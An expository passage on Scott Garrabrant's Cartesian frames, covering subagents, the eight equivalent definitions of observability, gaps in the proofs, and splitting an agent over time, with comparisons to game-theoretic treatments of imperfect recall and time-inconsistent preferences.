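By a second decomposition theorem, there is a morphism from C to D exactly when some assumption in C and some commitment by D's agent lead to equivalent frames.

A morphism (g, h) defines a frame in which C's agent faces D's environment. Its options are A, its states are F, and option a in state f gives the outcome a · h(f), which equals g(a) · f. Because the outcome is a · h(f), the frame's columns are copies of the columns of C that h reaches, so the frame is equivalent to C after assuming one of those states holds. Because the outcome is also g(a) · f, the frame's rows are copies of the rows of D that g reaches, so it is also equivalent to D after committing to those options.

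Conversely, an assumption gives a morphism from the original frame to the reduced one. This morphism keeps the options the same and maps each remaining state to itself. A commitment gives a morphism from the reduced frame to the original. If the two reduced frames are equivalent, these morphisms compose to give a morphism from C to D.

Let C be the driver without the country road and D the driver with it. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 choices of h, and exactly two of them work.

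- If h keeps each kind of weather the same, the middle frame is C's own table. C needs no assumption, and D's driver commits to avoiding the country road.
- If h sends every kind of weather to cloud, the seaside road and the highway both read 5, 5, 5. C's driver assumes cloud, D's driver commits to the highway, and both end up with a single certain 5.

There is no morphism from D to C. As long as the driver with the country road leaves some weather possible, her table contains a 6, which the other driver can't produce by giving up roads. If she rules out all weather, her table has no columns, and no commitment by the other driver can match that.

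Garrabrant found that a single morphism can mix two notions of strength, which correspond to the commitment and the assumption.

### When two agents are subagents of each other

Two agents can be subagents of each other, even when their tables aren't equivalent, though the word "subagent" suggests that the relation only goes one way. In Garrabrant's example, Alice can choose cake, choose pie or let Bob decide.

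| | Bob would choose cake | Bob would choose pie |
|---|---|---|
| cake | cake | cake |
| pie | pie | pie |
| let Bob decide | cake | pie |

Alice and Bob as a team have a simpler table:

| | one state |
|---|---|
| cake | cake |
| pie | pie |

Alice is a member of this team. For each of Bob's two preferences, a morphism from her table to the team's sends "let Bob decide" to whatever Bob would choose. The two morphisms reach both of her states.

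But Alice can also commit to not delegating. Each of her two remaining rows has the same entry whatever Bob prefers, so her columns are duplicates, and merging them gives the team's table. The team is thus an additive subagent of Alice. Alice's full table isn't equivalent to the team's, since it has three distinct rows and the team's has two.

Garrabrant compares this to mixed strategies in game theory, which choose between options at random. Alice's third row is like a mixture of the other two, with Bob as a random bit that her environment can't see. He informally conjectures that two finite frames are subagents of each other exactly when something like adding and deleting mixed strategies can turn one into the other. He has no simple description of all such pairs.

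The conjecture fails for infinite frames. Garrabrant's counterexample is an infinite table of letters. We can read the table as describing a host who puts either cake or pie in one of infinitely many numbered rooms, and a guest who enters one room or stays away.

| | no guest | room 1 | room 2 | room 3 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cake in room 1 | nothing | cake | nothing | nothing | … |
| pie in room 1 | nothing | pie | nothing | nothing | … |
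| cake in room 2 | nothing | nothing | cake | nothing | … |
| pie in room 2 | nothing | nothing | pie | nothing | … |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |

The host first commits to not putting cake in room 1. The row this removes isn't a mixture of other rows, because no other row gives cake in room 1. The new table isn't equivalent to the old one, because one column now contains pie but no cake. Then she also gives up pie in room 1. A guest who enters room 1 now finds nothing, the same as a guest who stays away, so these two columns merge. Renumbering the remaining rooms gives the original table again. The old and new tables are therefore subagents of each other.

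Commitments alone can't produce such a circle between finite tables, because every commitment that changes a finite table, up to equivalence, lowers its number of distinct rows. The circle with Alice and Bob is possible because the commitment lowers that number from three to two, and going from the team to one of its members raises it back to three.

A frame with no states passes the covering test against every frame, because the test checks each state and it has none. The driver who assumed S = {7}, for example, had three roads and no weather. She can "ensure" every set of worlds, yet she is a subagent of every agent, including one that can't ensure anything. It is therefore sensible to check that a frame has at least one state before interpreting a pass. If it does, a pass implies that a morphism exists, so the larger agent can ensure everything the subagent can. Every agent is also a subagent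 of ⊥, whose agent chooses the world directly.

The subagent relation can contain cycles, so it doesn't put agents in a strict order. *Cartesian Frames* lists the structure of "the algebra of subagency" as a topic for future work, including whether one can generate a collection of subagents with useful closure properties.

### One concept or two

Garrabrant thinks we should treat commitment and team membership primarily as one concept, with each as a special case, and he cites the simplicity of the categorical definition as partial support. He had also used "subagent" for both ideas in drafts of earlier writing, in sections on keeping an agent's parts aligned with the whole and on delegating robustly.

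The currying definition gives him a better argument than brevity. Z is a rule that turns a choice by C's agent into a choice by D's agent, and its columns supply whatever C's agent doesn't control. After a commitment, Z has one column, so C's choice determines D's, though some of D's options may never occur. For a team member, Z may have many columns, but all of D's options occur. Commitment and membership are therefore two restrictions on the same kind of rule, and every such rule can be broken down into a commitment and a membership.

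But the general relation also loses information that each special case provides. If someone is a team member, all the team's outcomes are still possible for her. If a finite agent has made a real commitment, further commitments can't bring back the original agent. If we know only that C is a subagent of D, we can't conclude either of these things. The general concept works well for asking whether C's choices can help settle D's, but the cake and pie example shows that it is a poor way to tell which agent is smaller.

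A reader with experience in category theory objected that mathematicians already have a standard notion of a part, the subobject, and that it is stricter than Garrabrant's. A subobject requires a single monomorphism, which is a special kind of morphism. *Bifinite Chu Spaces* states the condition for Chu spaces in general, which are the same objects as frames. The forward map must send different options to different options, and the backward map must reach every state.

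With this condition, a single morphism covers all of C's states. The rows it reaches in D form a copy of C's table, except that some columns may be repeated. The subobjects of D are therefore, up to equivalence, the frames that result from commitments. The standard notion captures half of Garrabrant's concept and leaves out team members who depend on what their teammates do. It also excludes the driver with no weather, because no morphism goes from her frame to a frame that has a state.

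The result changes if only tables without duplicates are allowed. *Bifinite Chu Spaces* shows that a monomorphism then only has to send different options to different options, and its backward map no longer has to reach every state. The coastal driver is then a subobject of the driver who has assumed sun, since the forward map sends each road to itself and the backward map sends sun to sun. But the coastal driver isn't a subagent of that driver, because that driver's table lacks the 1 that the seaside road gives in the rain.

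Which frames count as subobjects depends on whether the tables may contain duplicates, while the subagent relation is the same for all equivalent frames. Garrabrant wants duplicates to make no difference, so he has good reason to use his own definition. The reader accepted that the definition should reflect what Garrabrant wanted to express, and suggested that he might have deliberately chosen the name "subagents" over "subframes". Garrabrant's wider definition also includes the picker who chooses Alice's recipe or restaurant, because she is a member of the team that decides what Alice eats. She isn't a subobject of Alice, whether or not duplicates are allowed. Once the planner has chosen to cook, "soup, Thai" and "soup, pizza" both lead to soup, so no single morphism can keep the picker's four options distinct.

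## Splitting an agent by what it observes

Garrabrant defines observation as the ability to make a choice depend on something. The picker who chooses Alice's meal doesn't decide whether they cook, but she can settle on "soup if we cook, Thai if we eat out". A person who looks out of the window before deciding about the umbrella can make that decision depend on the weather in the same way. The definition doesn't refer to senses, signals or the order of events. It gives another way to split an agent, with one part for each thing the agent might observe.

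### Carrying out every conditional plan

A partition of the worlds puts each world in exactly one part. In the umbrella tables, one partition separates the two worlds with rain from the two worlds with sun. Suppose we assign an option to each part, such as "carry" to rain and "do not carry" to sun. The agent can observe the partition if, for every such assignment, the agent has a single option that carries out the assignment.

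To make this exact, let V be a finite partition of W, and let v(w) be the part that contains the world w. The agent of a frame with options A and states E can observe V if for every function f from V to A there is an option a_f such that, for every state e,

a_f · e = f(v(a_f · e)) · e.

In state e, the outcome of a_f belongs to one part, and f assigns an option to that part. The equation requires that option to give the same outcome in e.

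The long umbrella table has four options, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 ways to assign an option to rain and an option to sun. Here are four of them:

| assigned to rain | assigned to sun | option that carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| carry | do not carry | carry only if it rains |
| do not carry | carry | carry only if it is sunny |
| carry only if it rains | carry | carry |
| carry only if it is sunny | carry only if it rains | do not carry |

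The result of an assignment depends only on whether its option for rain brings an umbrella in the rain and whether its option for sun brings one in the sun. Each of the four rows therefore carries out four of the sixteen assignments. Together they cover all sixteen, so the person can observe the weather. The short table has two options and four assignments. It has no row for "carry" in rain and "do not carry" in sun, or for the reverse, so the person without a window can't observe the weather.

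Garrabrant's slides for *Cartesian Frames* define observation for one set of worlds at a time. An agent can observe a set S if, for any two options a₀ and a₁, it has an option a that has the same outcome as a₀ in every state where a's outcome is in S, and the same outcome as a₁ in every other state. An agent that can observe two sets can also observe their union, intersection and complements.

An agent can observe a finite partition exactly when it can observe each part. If it can observe each part, it can carry out any assignment of options to parts by patching. With three parts, it starts with the option assigned to the third part, replaces what that option does in the second part with what the second part's option does there, and then does the same for the first part. For n parts, this takes n − 1 patches.

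### Why an agent can't observe what it controls

If an agent can observe S, every column of its table lies wholly in S or wholly outside it. To see why, suppose that in some state e, option a₀ leads to a world in S and option a₁ leads to a world outside S. To observe S, the agent would need an option that matches a₁ whenever its own outcome is in S and a₀ whenever its own outcome is outside S. If this option's outcome in e were in S, it would have to equal the outcome of a₁, which is outside S. If it were outside S, it would have to equal the outcome of a₀, which is in S. So no such option exists.

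One such column is enough to rule out control of S, so an agent whose environment has at least one state can't both observe and control the same set. In the long umbrella table, the person observes the rain and controls whether she has an umbrella, but she can't observe whether she has one. Observing here means being able to base a choice on something the choice doesn't affect, so noticing an umbrella in her hand doesn't count. Garrabrant compares the sets an agent observes to its inputs and the sets it controls to its outputs.

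These inputs needn't reach the agent as information. In the table with the meteor, the agent can observe whether the meteor strikes, even though it was never born if the meteor does. Every option has the same outcome in that state, so any option matches whichever one is assigned to it. The meteor column removed all the agent's control, but the agent can still observe the weather.

An agent can also see something without observing it in the formal sense. The coastal driver who looks at the sky first has 27 policies, but her worlds are only the scores 1, 5, 6 and 7. The columns for rain, cloud and sun all contain a 5, so no partition of these worlds has a part for rain, and any set she can observe must contain all four scores or none. If the cells also recorded the weather, as in "5 in rain", she could observe it. What an agent observes, like what it controls, therefore depends on how finely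 the modeller describes the worlds.

### One promise for each part

Rebuilding an agent from its observations requires the product, written &, which is the dual of the sum. In a sum, the agent chooses which frame to act in, while in a product the environment chooses. *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* illustrates the difference with an AI supervisor that can take over either a mining robot or a drilling robot. The supervisor chooses the robot in the sum, but something in its environment, such as a human operator, chooses it in the product.

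Let C have options A and states E, and let D have options B and states F. Their product has

- every pair (a, b) as an option, with a in A and b in B,
- the states in E together with those in F, counted separately, and
- the outcome of a in a state from E, and the outcome of b in a state from F.

The agent has to prepare an option for each frame because it doesn't know which one it will face.

For each part S of V, assuming S gives the frame Assume_S(C), which keeps only the columns of C that lie wholly in S. The agent can observe V exactly when the product of these frames is equivalent to C.

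For the long umbrella table, assuming rain leaves one column. After we delete duplicate rows, it has two rows, "umbrella, rain" and "no umbrella, rain". Assuming sun similarly leaves "umbrella, sun" and "no umbrella, sun". The product has 2 × 2 = 4 rows and 1 + 1 = 2 columns:

| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| carry in rain, carry in sun | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| carry in rain, not in sun | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
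| not in rain, carry in sun | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| not in rain, not in sun | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |

The product is the long table with its rows renamed and reordered, so the person with the window passes the test. The short table gives the same two assumed frames, and therefore the same product. But the short table isn't equivalent to the long one, so the person without a window fails. The product includes two conditional policies that she doesn't have.

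A product of assumptions can add rows in which the umbrella depends on the weather, just as the sum of two commitments can add columns. The agent can observe the weather if and only if it already had those rows.

For a finite table with at least one row, the agent can observe V if no column is mixed and the number of distinct rows equals the product of the numbers of distinct rows in the assumed frames. If the coastal driver's worlds record the weather, her assumed frames have three distinct rows for rain, two for cloud and three for sun, for a product of 18. She fails if she can choose only among three roads, but she passes with her 27 policies because 18 of them are distinct.

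A mixed column also causes a failure, because every assumption deletes it. Suppose we divide the umbrella worlds by whether the person has an umbrella. Both columns of the long table are mixed, so neither assumed frame has any columns, and their product has none either.

*Controllables and Observables, Revisited* also shows that the agent of a product can ensure exactly the sets that both original agents can ensure. A person promised rain can ensure the twelve sets of umbrella worlds that contain at least one world with rain. A person promised sun can ensure the twelve that contain at least one world with sun. Nine sets are in both lists, and these are the sets that the person with the window can ensure.

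### Why the two tests agree

If C has at least one option and its agent can carry out every assignment on V, then C is equivalent to the product of its assumed frames.

1. No column is mixed. If a₀ led to a world in the part S and a₁ to a world in another part in the same state, we could assign a₁ to S and a₀ to every other part. No option could carry out this assignment, by the argument given above for a single set.
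2. Each state of C therefore survives exactly one of the assumptions, so C and the product have the same states.
3. An option of the product is a list with one option of C for each part. Every option a of C occurs in it as the list (a, a, …, a), with the same row.
4. Every list is also an assignment, because it gives an option for each part. The option of C that carries it out has the same row as the list. The two tables therefore have the same distinct rows, and they are equivalent.

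For the other direction, we assume C is equivalent to the product. Adding or deleting duplicates doesn't change what an agent can observe, so we only need to show that the product's agent can observe V. An assignment gives a whole list to each part. We build a new list by taking the rain entry from the list assigned to rain, the sun entry from the list assigned to sun, and so on. In a rainy state only the rain entry matters, so the new list has the same outcome there as the list assigned to rain. The same holds for the other parts, so the new list carries out the assignment.

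If C has no options, there are no assignments to carry out, so the agent observes every partition of a nonempty W. It also passes the other test, because the product has no options either and its extra states are only duplicates.

This direction of the proof uses only one fact about the assumed frames, that all the worlds in each frame belong to its part. Any other frames with that property would also work, so to show that an agent can observe V, it is enough to find some whose product is equivalent to C. To show that it can't, one can form the assumed frames and check that their product is not equivalent to C.

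### A team with one member for each observation

The frames in this product are usually not subagents of the original agent. In the long umbrella table, for example, the part that is guaranteed rain has two options and one state. A morphism from its frame to the long table would have to send "carry" to a row with "umbrella, rain" in both columns, but the table has no such row. The product therefore rebuilds the agent from versions that know more than it does.

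Garrabrant has another definition, in which the pieces are genuine subagents. It uses the idea of an agent being powerless outside a set S, which means that whenever one of its options leads to a world outside S in some state, all its other options lead to the same world in that state. Each column of the agent's table therefore either lies wholly in S or has the same world in every row.

An agent can observe V if its frame is equivalent to a tensor (the frame of a team) with one member for each part, where each member is powerless outside its part. For the umbrella, one member decides what to do in the rain:

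| | rain | sun, umbrella | sun, no umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|
| carry | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun | no umbrella, sun |
| do not carry | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun | no umbrella, sun |

In the last two columns, it is sunny and the other member has decided about the umbrella. The other member's table is the same with rain and sun swapped. In general, one can build the member for a part S by taking the product of Assume_S(C) with a passive observer's frame. This frame has a single option, and it has one state for each world of C outside S.

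The tensor's states are pairs of functions, as in the button game. There are 9 × 9 = 81 possible pairs here, but only two give the same outcome in both tables for every pair of options. In one, it rains and the second member's situation reflects the first member's choice. In the other, it is sunny and the roles are reversed. With two states and 2 × 2 = 4 joint options, the tensor is the long umbrella table.

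Members of this kind always let the whole agent observe its partition. To see why, suppose there are two parts, S and the rest, and we want the team to act as (a₁, b₁) when the outcome is in S and as (a₂, b₂) otherwise. It can do this by choosing (a₁, b₂). If the outcome is in S, the second member is powerless, so replacing b₂ with b₁ changes nothing, and the outcome is that of (a₁, b₁). If the outcome is outside S, the first member is powerless, so replacing a₁ with a₂ changes nothing, and the outcome is that of (a₂, b₂).

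### Taking control of the weather and giving it back

The remaining definition of observation combines two operations used to divide an agent into team members. Internalizing the weather moves it into the agent, and externalizing it moves it back to the environment. An agent with at least one option can observe V exactly when internalizing V and then externalizing it gives a frame equivalent to the original.

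Internalizing the weather in the long umbrella table gives eight options and one state. Deleting duplicates leaves four rows, one for each world, so the agent picks both the weather and what to do about the umbrella. Externalizing the weather divides these rows into a class for rain and a class for sun. The agent chooses one world from each class, which gives four options, and the environment chooses the class, so we get the long table back.

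When we internalize the weather, the short table also becomes the table with one row for each world, so the round trip turns the short table into the long one. The agent gives up its power over the weather but can still match the umbrella to it.

One reader suggested that externalizing alone would make V observable. Garrabrant answered with the short umbrella table. Externalizing the weather leaves that table unchanged, so the person still can't observe the weather.

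He thinks one could use externalizing to define a weaker kind of observation that might fit philosophical intuition better. An agent observes V in this weaker sense if it can observe V in the strict sense after V has been externalized. For example, Alice can cook soup or curry, or eat out for Thai or pizza. She controls whether she cooks, so she can't observe it in the strict sense. Externalizing that choice leaves the picker, whose four options each pair a recipe with a restaurant. The picker can strictly observe whether Alice cooks, so Alice can observe it in the weaker sense. This seems right, since she knows whether she is cooking when she chooses a recipe.

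### The eight definitions

Garrabrant proves that eight definitions of observability are equivalent for a finite partition V of a nonempty set of worlds, except in some cases where the agent has no options. Most of the definitions come in pairs, in which one requires that suitable frames exist and the other specifies how to build them.

1. Subsets: the agent can observe each part of V separately.
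2. Conditional policies: for every assignment of options to parts, some option carries it out.
3. Additive: C is equivalent to a product with one frame for each part, whose worlds all belong to that part.
4. Assuming: C is equivalent to the product of the frames that result from assuming each part.
5. Multiplicative: C is equivalent to a tensor with one member for each part, who is powerless outside it.
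6. Constructive multiplicative: the same, with each member built from an assumption and a passive observer.
7. Internalizing and externalizing: the agent has no options, or C is equivalent to a frame that results from internalizing V and then externalizing it in some frame.
8. Constructive internalizing and externalizing: the same, starting from C itself.

### Updating on an observation or only acting on it

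Garrabrant calls the additive split updateful and the multiplicative split updateless. In the additive split, the part of the agent that sees rain is promised that it will rain, and it treats the sunny worlds as if they didn't exist. In the multiplicative split, the sunny worlds stay in that part's table, but it is promised that its choices make no difference when it is sunny.

When the agent really can observe the weather, both splits rebuild the same agent. Garrabrant prefers the multiplicative split, although it is more complicated, because he thinks it works better when observation is only approximate. He argues that it makes sense to speak of a subagent that has a very small effect on worlds where it doesn't make its observation.

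We can try this on a person who has no window but hears a forecast that is sometimes wrong:

| | rain, forecast right | rain, forecast wrong | sun, forecast right | sun, forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carry | umbrella, rain | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun | umbrella, sun |
| do not carry | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun | no umbrella, sun |
| carry if the forecast is rain | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun | umbrella, sun |
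| carry if the forecast is sun | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun | no umbrella, sun |

She can't observe the rain, because each assumed frame has four distinct rows and their product has sixteen, while she has only four. But we can still split her into a member who acts when the forecast is rain and a member who acts when it is sun. The first member affects a sunny world only when the forecast is wrong. If the forecast is usually right, that member is nearly powerless outside rain, as Garrabrant's argument requires. A promise of rain, however, would be false in the last column, and assuming rain would delete that column however often it occurs.

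Garrabrant doesn't prove this argument as a theorem. A frame has no probabilities, so the table is the same whether the forecast is wrong once a year or every other day. The definition of "powerless" also has no degrees, and he doesn't define a nearly powerless member or show that a team of such members approximates an agent who can observe.

The argument also compares the updateless view with a very rigid kind of updating, which deletes the sunny states after a forecast of rain. Suppose rain and sun are equally likely and the forecast is right nine times in ten. Before updating, the member who acts on a forecast of rain affects a rainy state with probability 0.45 and a sunny one with probability 0.05. Updating on the forecast divides both numbers by 0.5, giving 0.9 and 0.1. The odds are nine to one either way, so someone who wanted the best average result would make the same choice about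 the umbrella with or without updating, provided nothing in the environment depended on their policy. The example therefore counts against deleting the sunny states, but not against using the forecast to update their probability.

### Gaps in the proofs

The 2021 paper *Cartesian Frames* covers only part of the theory and leaves out observation. The support for the eight definitions therefore comes from Garrabrant's posts and from readers who checked them. One reader checked the proofs closely, partly with Rohin Shah's help, and found several gaps.

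The most serious problem was a counterexample to the equivalence itself. It uses the null frame, which has no options and no states. Its agent can observe every partition under the assuming definition, because the product of null frames is null. The constructive multiplicative definition uses a tensor instead. For two parts, the tensor of two null frames has no options but one state, because there is exactly one way to choose two functions between empty sets, so it is not equivalent to the null frame. The reader confirmed that the equivalence holds if the multiplicative definitions make an exception for agents with no options, as the two definitions on internalizing and externalizing do.

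Garrabrant requires W to be nonempty for a similar reason. If there are no worlds, the only partition has no parts, and there is exactly one assignment, which assigns nothing. An agent with no options has none that carries out this assignment, so it fails the definition by conditional policies. It passes the definition from subsets, which restricts only pairs of options.

Another gap was in the proof for the tensor, which relied on the claim that if it rains, every option of the sun member corresponds to the same rainy state in the rain member's table. This claim fails if the table has duplicate columns, such as light rain and heavy rain with the same outcomes. "Carry" might then correspond to light rain and "do not carry" to heavy rain. The two rainy columns give the tensor four rainy states instead of one. All four are duplicates, so the theorem still holds, and the repaired proof starts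 by deleting duplicates.

The proof also goes through the parts one at a time and needs to merge two of them. Assuming "rain or sun" gives a table equivalent to the product of assuming rain and assuming sun, and the reader proved that this equivalence holds for any two disjoint sets that the agent can observe. The proof originally used a stronger claim, that the two tables are the same up to names. That claim is false for the table with the meteor, because the assumption leaves four rows and the product has 4 × 4 = 16, of which only four are distinct.

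Another step in the proof did not cover parts that never occur. Suppose we divide the worlds into rain, sun and meteor, but use the long umbrella table, where no meteor is possible. The proof still needs a frame for the meteor part. The reader proposed the frame ⊤, which has one option and no states. *Cartesian Frames Definitions* lists ⊤ as the identity of the product, so including it changes nothing and the repair works.

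Cartesian frames have also been formalised in HOL, a theorem prover. The prover accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, so a proof can't overlook cases such as an empty set or a duplicate column. It checks only the statements that someone has entered, and it can't show that a definition captures what people mean by observing.

### Partitions with infinitely many parts

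All eight definitions concern finite partitions. Garrabrant expects that many of them extend to infinite partitions and that the resulting theory is probably good, but he doesn't develop it. At least two of the definitions are not equivalent for infinite partitions.

Suppose a person will see a whole number and then say yes or no, and each world records both the number and the answer. Her options are all the rules under which she says yes to only finitely many numbers. If we divide the worlds by the number she sees, she can observe each part separately, because changing her answer to one number still leaves finitely many yeses. She therefore satisfies the definition from subsets. Suppose we then assign to each number the rule of saying yes to that number alone. To carry out this assignment, she would have to say yes to every number, which none of her rules allows, so she does not satisfy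 the definition by conditional policies. With finitely many parts, she could build the required rule by changing one part at a time, but here there are infinitely many.

She also fails the assuming definition, because the product of her assumed frames includes the rule of always saying yes. The proof that this definition agrees with the conditional policies definition doesn't depend on the number of parts, so the two definitions also agree for infinite partitions.

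## Splitting an agent over time

A person who looks at the sky in the morning can base her decision to take an umbrella on the weather, but not her decision the night before to go to bed early. The definition of observation can't express this difference, because it applies to her whole policy at once. Garrabrant addresses this problem in the last post of his sequence, using an example in which two players write a three-digit binary number together and the finished number is the world. Yosef chooses the first and third digits, Zoe chooses the second, and each can see the digits already written.

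Each of Yosef's options is a policy consisting of a first digit and a rule for choosing the third digit once he has seen Zoe's. There are two possible first digits and four possible rules, so he has 2 × 4 = 8 policies. Zoe's four policies are the columns.

| | Zoe writes 0 | Zoe writes 1 | Zoe copies Yosef | Zoe does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, then 0 | 000 | 010 | 000 | 010 |
| 0, then 1 | 001 | 011 | 001 | 011 |
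| 0, then copy Zoe | 000 | 011 | 000 | 011 |
| 0, then the opposite of Zoe | 001 | 010 | 001 | 010 |
| 1, then 0 | 100 | 110 | 110 | 100 |
| 1, then 1 | 101 | 111 | 111 | 101 |
| 1, then copy Zoe | 100 | 111 | 111 | 100 |
| 1, then the opposite of Zoe | 101 | 110 | 110 | 101 |

Yosef can't observe Zoe's digit in this table. If she copies him, her digit depends on his, and an agent can't observe what it affects. Even if she ignored him, he would need an option whose first digit always matches the one she is going to write, and he has none. Yet he can use her digit when he chooses his last digit.

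Garrabrant solves this by externalizing the first digit, which moves that choice into the environment. The remaining agent needs a rule for each possible first digit, so it has 4 × 4 = 16 options. Once we delete duplicates, there is one column for each combination of the first two digits and one row for each way the third digit can depend on them. This agent can observe Zoe's digit. In general, when a partition T describes what has happened by a certain time, an agent can observe V after T if it can observe V once we externalize T.

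Yosef now controls one fewer digit, but his table has grown from eight rows to sixteen because each policy must now cover both possible first digits. Before, a policy that started with 0 didn't need a rule for what to write after a 1.

### A subagent for each moment

When worlds are complete histories, every moment gives a partition of them, in which two histories belong to the same part if they agree up to that moment. Later moments give finer partitions. Before the game all eight numbers are in one part, and at the end each number has a part to itself. Externalizing each partition in the original table gives a sequence of agents, and we can count what each of them observes and controls among the 256 sets of worlds:

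| moment | distinct options | sets observed | sets controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| before the game | 8 | 2 | 162 |
| after the first digit | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| after the second digit | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| after the third digit | 1 | 256 | 0 |

Before the game, Yosef controls whether the number starts with 0 and whether the last two digits match. He observes only the two trivial sets, the set of all worlds and the empty set. After the first digit, he still controls whether the last two digits match, and he observes every set that depends only on the first two digits. Zoe's move changes nothing in the table, because her choice was already part of his environment. At the end of the game, he no longer controls anything.

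Garrabrant proves that in every such sequence, the agent never gains control of a set and never loses the ability to observe one as time passes. He likens time to a ritual in which the agent gives up control of the world in exchange for being able to condition on it.

He also proves that each agent in the sequence is a multiplicative subagent (a team member) of the one before. Take a partition V and a finer partition U. The agent after V has to pick an option from each of V's classes of options, and each of those classes consists of one or more of U's classes. Two team members can share this job. One, y, picks a fine class within each coarse class, and the other, x, picks an option within each fine class. If the environment supplies the coarse class b and the state e, the outcome is

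x(y(b)) · e.

The member who chooses x is the agent after U, so the earlier agent is made up of a team that includes the later one. Each agent in the sequence lasts from its moment to the end of the game, whereas the teammates give separate time slices. In Yosef's case, one teammate chooses the first digit, the next has nothing to choose, and the last chooses the rule for the third digit.

### Keeping worlds or eliminating them

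Another view of time is that worlds disappear as time passes. When Yosef writes 0, we delete the four numbers that start with 1, which leaves a table with four rows and two distinct columns. When Zoe then writes 1, we delete two more numbers, and Yosef chooses between 010 and 011. Each step is a commitment or an assumption, and there is a different agent for each possible course of the game.

With partitions, worlds become distinguishable as time passes but none are deleted, and there is one agent for each moment. The agent for the moment after the first digit still has a rule for what to write after a 1, even if the digit was 0. The smaller tables better match how people usually think about a choice they face, but Garrabrant considers the partitions better motivated, in line with his preference for updateless decompositions.

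He calls this account his favourite for the moment and says he has only touched the surface of the subject. One alternative he suggests considers all pairs of partitions such that some subagent could choose the part of one while observing the other, without fixing a sequence of moments in advance. The limit on how finely the agent can choose, given how finely it observes, looks to him a lot like time. He also suspected that the partial observation that comes with time might be the same as the kind that comes from describing worlds coarsely, but a reader replied with an example that suggests they are different.

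Logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows, is a bigger difficulty. An example is not knowing whether a particular large number is prime. Frames start from a set of possible worlds. A frame for someone who hasn't done the calculation would need a column for each answer, but one answer contradicts arithmetic, so its column doesn't describe a possible world. Garrabrant calls extending frames to logical uncertainty a major open problem.

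In a related puzzle, an agent receives a proof of what it is about to do and then has to choose. Although the proof arrives before the choice, it isn't an ordinary observation, because the choice helps determine whether the proof exists. Garrabrant would like to say that the decision about how to respond to such a proof comes earlier in "logical time" than the proof.

His later work on finite factored sets, published in 2021, keeps the partitions and the goal of deriving time from a static structure, but replaces the single division into agent and environment with any number of factors. These are partitions of the worlds such that choosing one part from each always picks out exactly one world. For example, the three digits are factors of the eight numbers. The history of a partition is the smallest set of factors that determines it, and one partition comes before another if its history is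 part of the other's. The second digit comes before the question of whether the last two digits match, because that question depends on both the second digit and the third. The order of the partitions thus follows from the factors, whereas in the account with frames one has to supply it.

### A separate agent for each information set

Game theorists began splitting players over time in the 1950s. They treated a player as several agents, one for each information set, which is a group of decision points in a game tree that the player can't tell apart. Each agent has the player's payoffs. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces this idea to Harold Kuhn's work of 1953. Reinhard Selten used the same idea in 1975, and game theorists call the resulting game the agent normal form.

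In the language of frames, these agents are the members of a team, and together they always have all of the player's options. It is less clear whether the player chooses well whenever each member does.

Tewolde and colleagues give an example in which a player chooses left or right twice and, at the second choice, has forgotten the first.

| | second choice: right | second choice: left |
|---|---|---|
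| first choice: right | 2 | 0 |
| first choice: left | 0 | 1 |

The best plan is to go right both times, for a payoff of 2. But if both agents go left, either one switching alone would lower the payoff from 1 to 0. This would still be true if the best plan's payoff were a million, so separately optimal choices can be arbitrarily worse than the best plan.

If the player remembers the first choice, one agent makes the second choice after right and another makes it after left. The agent after right gets 2 by going right, so the first agent does best to go right too. This assumes the agent after right would choose sensibly even if nobody expects to reach that point. Otherwise that agent could plan to go left, which doesn't lower its payoff as long as the first choice is left, and the plan would give the first agent a reason to keep choosing left.

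With that requirement, splitting does no harm to a player with perfect recall, meaning one who reaches any two points she can't tell apart through the same sequence of information sets and actions. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, report that the equilibria among such a player's agents lead to the same outcomes as her optimal plans. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists three independent conditions that together make up perfect recall: players never forget what they did, they never forget what they knew, and each can order her own decisions unambiguously into past, present and future.

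### Selves who want different things

The agents in the agent normal form all have the same payoffs. In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz studied a person whose preferences change simply because time passes, such as someone who gives extra weight to whatever is happening today. Her later selves may reject a plan that was best when she made it.

Suppose someone counts today's costs and benefits in full and all later ones at half. On Monday she can do a short job, which costs her 1 that day and pays 4 on Wednesday. She can also wait and do a long job on Tuesday, which costs 6 that day and pays 10 on Wednesday, but there isn't time for both. Her two selves value the choices as follows:

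| | on Monday | on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| short job on Monday | −1 + 2 = 1 | no longer available |
| long job on Tuesday | −3 + 5 = 2 | −6 + 5 = −1 |
| neither | 0 | 0 |

A planner who doesn't foresee the disagreement waits for the long job and then doesn't do it, so she ends up with nothing. A planner who does foresee it knows she won't do the long job, so she does the short one, which is worth 1 to her on Monday. Strotz called this consistent planning, which means choosing the best of the plans one will actually follow.

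Commitment is the other remedy. If she can arrange on Monday to be unable to back out of the long job on Tuesday, she gets the plan worth 2. This is consistent with the earlier result that giving up options never raises an agent's guaranteed payoff, because the option to back out belongs to her Tuesday self, who is part of the environment in her Monday self's table. Giving up that option removes a row from the whole person's table but a column from her Monday self's table, and removing columns can raise the guaranteed payoff.

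### The absent-minded driver

Selves with the same preferences can also disagree if the player forgets. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a man in a bar planning his drive home. If he leaves the highway at the first exit, he ends up in a disastrous area, for a payoff of 0. The second exit leads home, for a payoff of 4. If he passes both, he has to spend the night at a motel, for a payoff of 1. He is absent-minded, so when he reaches an exit, he can't tell whether it is the first or the second.

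If a separate self acted at each exit and each could choose freely, the pair would have these results:

| | second self exits | second self continues |
|---|---|---|
| first self exits | 0 | 0 |
| first self continues | 4 | 1 |

Since the driver can't tell the exits apart, he has to follow the same rule at both. Without a random device, he can either always exit, for a payoff of 0, or always continue, for a payoff of 1. In terms of frames, he is like a team that has committed to both members doing the same thing, which rules out the one combination that leads home.

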